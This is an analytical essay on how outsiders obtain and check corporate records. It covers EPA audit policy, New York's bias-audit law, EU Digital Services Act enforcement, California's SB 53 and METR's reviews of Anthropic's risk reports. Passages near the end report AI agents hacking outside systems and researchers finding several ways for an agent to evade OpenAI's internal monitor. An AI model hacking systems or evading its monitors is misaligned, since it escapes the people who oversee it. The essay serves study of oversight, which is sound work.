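The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state laws and refused to create its own privilege for audits. In 1995 it instead offered to reduce or waive the fine if a company found a violation through its own documented audit, disclosed it and corrected it within 60 days. The offer excluded repeated violations, crimes and anything that presented serious or imminent harm.

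Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations in general. They found that the typical disclosure was relatively minor, such as failing to send the EPA a required report. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) notes that the two researchers judged severity by the size of the fine before any reduction. This measure is sensible but rough, because a missing report about a large store of toxic chemicals could matter a great deal even if the fine was small.

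One explanation is that companies reported trivial violations and hid serious ones. Another is that they had few serious ones, or fixed them without reporting them. The policy's exclusions must also explain some of the pattern, because a company had less to gain from reporting a violation that the EPA would punish anyway.

Stafford's simple model makes the first explanation plausible. Suppose a company has found a violation. If it confesses, it pays *R*, the reduced fine plus the cost of putting things right. If it keeps quiet, inspectors discover the violation with probability *s*, and the company then pays *F*, the full fine plus the same cost. A company that cares only about money will confess when *R* is less than *s* × *F*. The invented figures below are for a case where the EPA waives the whole fine for a confession and otherwise has a 10% chance of discovering the violation.

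| | Missing report | Substandard waste tank |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of putting it right | $500 | $400,000 |
| Full fine | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of confessing (*R*) | $500 | $400,000 |
| Expected cost of silence (*s* × *F*) | $2,050 | $100,000 |
| Does the company confess? | Yes | No |

In the model, the owner of the tank would confess only if the chance of discovery rose above 40%. Forgiving the fine makes little difference to the owner because the repair is so expensive. This implies that leniency will have little effect on deliberate violations unless inspections or fines increase. The model leaves out conscience and reputation, which presumably lead some companies to confess anyway.

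An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in a system just before releasing it is more like the owner of the tank. Admitting it could mean months of delay and a lost lead over a competitor, and no regulator can waive those consequences. Protecting the test report from lawsuits would probably encourage the developer to record minor problems. For serious ones, the model suggests that the likelihood of an outsider finding out, for instance by retesting the system, matters more than this protection.

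### Truthful records at AI developers

These findings suggest which records an auditor in the biological weapons case can trust. Logs that the testing software creates automatically deserve the most confidence because nobody chose what to enter, especially if an outsider holds the hashes. A reported score deserves a fair amount of confidence if the developer knew that someone might regrade the transcripts. The memo explaining why the company accepted the risk is the hardest to rely on, because no one can check a reason by measuring it again, and the memo's author may have had a future lawsuit in mind.

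METR's review of Anthropic's risk report provides one direct example of an inaccuracy at a frontier developer. It arose when the company summarised a staff survey for publication. Some of the staff surveyed had at first given answers that were inconvenient for the company, so they don't seem to have been too afraid to do so. One case can't show how common such errors are.

Employees can contradict a false record if they are free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after they became public. People who had signed such an agreement would have been poor witnesses for an auditor, even if they knew a record was false.

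When a company's lawyers commission red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, the legal privilege that protects the report from plaintiffs also prevents researchers from seeing it. This makes it hard to study whether privileged reports are franker than others.

A study modelled on the one in Gujarat could answer much of this. Several developers would agree to have their testing software send a log of every run to an outside team. Staff would write their test reports as usual, but for a random half of the tests they would know in advance that the outside team would regrade the transcripts and repeat some runs. The researchers would then compare all the reports with the logs and count how many left out a failed run, misstated a score or misdescribed how a test was run.

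If checking worked as well as it did in Gujarat, and cut the share of false reports from 29% to about 5%, the study would need roughly 40 tests in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If checking worked half as well, the study would need about 200 in each. Both figures are minimums, because tests at the same company resemble one another and there are few companies to study.

Measuring candour would need a separate comparison, since software can't log an opinion. Researchers could tell a random half of the experts that only colleagues would read their memo, and the rest that an auditor would. After each assessment, an outside interviewer would ask the experts in confidence what had worried them most about the model, then check whether the memo mentioned it. If those worries appeared in 70% of the memos for colleagues but only 40% of those for auditors, the critics would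 be right that an outside reader makes people more guarded. If the two figures were close, supporters could reasonably say that the fear was exaggerated.

The researchers couldn't promise anyone protection from a court, so this would measure the effect of an auditor, not a lawsuit. To study lawsuits, they could compare memos written before and after someone sued the company, although other things would also have changed in the meantime.

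A study of AI developers might also underestimate how much surprise checks achieved, because testers who heard about a check in the next office would probably take more care with their own reports. In Gujarat, there was tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system after the colleges had repeated one of their readings there.

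## Whether outsiders obtain the records and act on them

Gujarat's pollution regulator made little use of the audit reports it received. Several disclosure laws elsewhere have been in force long enough to show who reads such records and what happens afterward. One of the earliest covers hiring software in New York City.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* lists the employer's main duties, which are to commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the results on the employer's website, and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool on them. The city passed the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of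 Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

The auditor must work out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then divide each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The employer has to publish the ratio but doesn't have to act on it, though a rejected applicant might use it in a lawsuit under older discrimination law.

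In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for documents a job applicant could find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of software.

The 95% of these employers with nothing on their websites weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's decisions. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this definition, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such software, may honestly believe that its recruiters make the decisions, or may be ignoring the law.

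The 18 postings would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth, so they called the result "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software is fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the high ratios.

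A regulator could in principle find out which explanation is right. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

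These were only potential breaches, for much the same reason that Wright and colleagues couldn't count violations. But a gap of 17 to one suggests that the department could have found more of them by checking more carefully.

The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Inspectors should worry about those employers most, but if they look for violations by reading posted audits, they will mostly examine employers who posted one.

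Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little enforcement on its own initiative and kept incomplete documentation itself. In response to the audit, the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The most obvious gap in this scheme is that employers don't have to record a decision that the law doesn't apply to them. If every employer that used screening software had to keep a dated note of its reasons, the department could ask for the note, and an empty website would be much less ambiguous. Applicants still wouldn't know the reasons unless the employer also had to publish the note.

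### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes more duties and has a stronger regulator. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the assessment and the audit report with confidential passages removed.

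The public gets these reports late. The first platforms to come under the rules had to complete their assessments around the end of August 2023, but most published them about 15 months later, in November 2024, after the first audits.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaign and research organisations, analysed this first round in March 2025. It found that the platforms had focused on harmful posts by users and paid too little attention to their own design choices, such as how they recommend content. The platforms also gave too few figures for outsiders to judge whether their safeguards worked. Reed and colleagues found a similar problem in AI developers' system cards, where readers could see that the company had considered a danger but could not check its conclusion.

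The Act does not require platforms to publish the supporting documents, so even a conscientious report would have left a lot out. Only regulators can demand those documents, and they have done so.

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. The European Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch, and gave the company 24 hours to produce it. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the scheme. Two days later TikTok suspended the scheme itself, and in August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

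The Commission obtained this result about as quickly as any regulator has from a duty to keep records, and without first reading an assessment. Because the law required TikTok to have an assessment before the launch, failing to produce one was a suspected breach. In New York, by contrast, an employer with no audit to show might not be breaking the law.

### The order to preserve Grok's records

The Commission went further with X. People had used X's chatbot, Grok, extensively to produce nude images of women and children, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. X was already under an order to preserve documents about its recommendation algorithms. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates that order to January 2025, when critics were claiming that X had amplified far-right content before the German elections.

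In January 2026 the Commission extended the order, requiring X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that such an order means "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", because the Commission doubts the platform's compliance and may want to see the documents.

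The Commission issued this order before opening any investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes it as a preventive measure. An order like this would be most useful to the outsider in the biological weapons case in the first days after a suspicion arises, before routine deletion removes the messages she needs.

VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports that the Commission had also received X's formal response to a request for information and was evaluating it. The month before, the Commission had fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, according to Storyboard18's *EU orders X to preserve Grok data*. Part of the fine was for obstructing outside researchers who wanted public data from the platform.

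On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the matters under investigation, including whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, and whether X had sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding them.

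Whether X sent the special assessment in time should be easier to resolve than whether an assessment was diligent, because judging diligence requires reading the assessment and whatever evidence X had when it wrote it. The preservation order can't recover anything X deleted before January 2026. The three-year rule should protect the supporting documents for any formal assessment, but a chat between two engineers about whether to delay a feature may not count as one.

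The public knows which questions the Commission is asking but hasn't seen the documents. The order expires on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it again.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, including by demanding documents. No demand seems to have become public. The Office may have made some privately, since the Act lets it start with an informal dialogue and doesn't require it to announce requests. For now, the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is better evidence of how it uses such powers.

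The Office also relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. METR says it gives the Office technical assistance and has partnered in the past with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It therefore helps a regulator and has worked with companies that the regulator supervises, probably because few other organisations have the skills.

### What frontier developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, published that December. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after people began using their models.

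The fall is partly due to changes in how the index was measured. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The index also gives credit for disclosing information even if it's wrong, and a company could gain points for describing a badly designed test. Still, developers don't seem to have become more open during a year in which their models became much more capable.

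Those scores predate California's SB 53, which took effect the following month and made some disclosures compulsory. In an early example of outsiders using such disclosures, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's published framework, this rating required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its users' intentions, and that the company hadn't put them in place.

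OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

Without access to OpenAI's files, the Midas Project compared what the company had promised in one public document with what it reported in another. Supporters of publication hope for this sort of check. But the group couldn't establish how autonomous the model was, because that depended on tests it hadn't seen. It also depended on California's attorney general to act on its complaint, since only the attorney general can enforce the law.

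SB 53 was less useful when OpenAI's agents hacked into outside systems that summer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the hack fell outside the law, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. With few exceptions, SB 53 treats an incident as critical only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law didn't entitle outsiders to learn about the breach of Hugging Face, but they did because OpenAI published its own report and METR conducted a brief independent investigation.

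The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California promises next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

Outsiders can't easily measure compliance in the law's first year. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, but incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until 2027. Until then, state officials may know considerably more than the public about whether developers are complying.

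### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly shown its risk assessments to METR since 2025, which provides an unusually long record of outside review. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. METR conceded that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

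The error about the staff survey came to light in the second year of this arrangement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also makes a broader criticism of that report, pointing out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace anyone entirely. By then, Anthropic was preparing changes to the report, so METR (2026) published one review of the existing text and another that took the expected changes into account.

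Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and dealt with acceleration directly. Its contents list includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, though Anthropic had its own reasons to watch the trend.

Anthropic also disclosed at least one embarrassing matter in the August report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes the company's disclosure that for 11 months it had not applied its bioweapon filters to exchanges with contractors. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, and took this as a moderately good sign, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

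Readers of the public version can only presume that it is complete. Outside reviewers could check a little more, depending on their access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find weaknesses in its argument, but would have trouble discovering that the company had left out a bad result.

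METR had much more information for the section on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

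METR could then compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two was plausible.

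METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true of a figure of 1.97, but a reader could take it to mean a figure well below 2, such as 1.3 or 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

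METR itself estimated, as of October, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 times or three times the old one. The estimate is based partly on a combined score on many tests, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

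Readers can't see much of the other evidence behind this wide range, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

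### What both sides can take from the November assessment

Supporters of record-keeping can point out that METR used Anthropic's own files to identify a misleading impression in a published risk report within three months. If Anthropic had kept only the public version, METR would have had nothing to compare it with. The internal test scores also came with dates, including the day each unreleased model became available to most staff, so METR could place those models on a timeline that no outsider could have drawn without the records. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, even though Anthropic had the power to redact.

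Critics can reply that the public had to take those conclusions largely on trust. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa reports, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That reason is plausible, and more than commercial if faster AI progress is itself dangerous, but it is hard for an outsider to test.

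The case also bears on candour. The wording was more reassuring in the public report than in the private one, as critics would predict. But Anthropic shared the private version with METR, an outside evaluator, and still admitted in it that the factor might exceed two. Here, the company seems to have been more guarded with the public than with its reviewer. Staff may have been franker still in messages that METR never saw, so the case doesn't rule out the guardedness that critics have in mind.

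Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms for later work. A METR team would get access much like an employee's, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

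The November assessment began before this announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The next assessment should show how much difference the narrower categories make. A company could still redact a good deal as "architecture", and the exception for legally privileged material leaves its lawyers some influence over what outsiders can read about.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The assessment may have hastened the statement, but the timing alone can't show that.

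OpenAI provides a clearer case of access leading to change. In October 2026 two researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported on three weeks of testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade the system. They also found that it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers found most of this by probing a working system, which they couldn't have done with an archive of old test results.

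### Publication, regulators and auditors compared

The table compares the three routes by which records reach outsiders in these cases. It uses "auditor" loosely to include METR, which the companies invited but did not pay.

| | Publication | Regulator's request | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Summaries that the company wrote | Internal documents, if the regulator knows to ask for them | Internal documents, data and staff's explanations |
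| Who sees it | Anyone | Officials | The auditor, then the public in redacted form |
| Who can withhold material | The company | The company, at the risk of a fine | The company, within the agreed terms or the law |
| Staff and skills | Readers with spare time, some of them specialists | Lawyers and investigators, with technical help | Several specialists in model testing for weeks or months |
| Typical delay | 15 months for the first EU reports | A day's deadline in the TikTok Lite case, though investigations take much longer | About three months for the August risk report |
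| Example of a result | A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex | TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme | METR corrected the impression that Anthropic's report gave |

Publication requires the least from outsiders and can reach people a company would never invite to inspect its records. Someone at the Midas Project only had to compare two documents. But publication works badly when nobody knows who was supposed to publish, as in New York, and readers can't ask follow-up questions.

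A regulator can ask that question and penalise a company that refuses to answer, but it also has to understand what it receives. New York's department struggled to tell whether companies had complied with a law about posting documents on websites. The AI Office has a much harder job, since its staff may have to judge whether a developer tried hard enough to get dangerous advice out of a model.

METR's work gives some idea of how many people such a job would take. Covering a single kind of risk at a single company took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 weeks of work. Repeating this twice a year at five developers would take about 275 weeks of work, or a permanent staff of around six specialists. Adding biological and cyber risks might triple that. Any rich government could afford 18 salaries, but it would be competing for these specialists with the companies it wanted to examine.

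An auditor working inside a company has the best chance of finding a record that nobody outside knew existed, because staff can mention it in an interview. But METR can't fine anyone or compel Anthropic to hand over a file, and it had access partly because Anthropic wanted it there. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to invite an auditor, which is a reason to make audits compulsory, as Illinois will from 2028.

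One way of obtaining records can help another. A regulator's usual difficulty is knowing what to request, and METR has published a list of the kinds of evidence it found important but couldn't disclose. An official with the power to demand documents could use that list almost unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.
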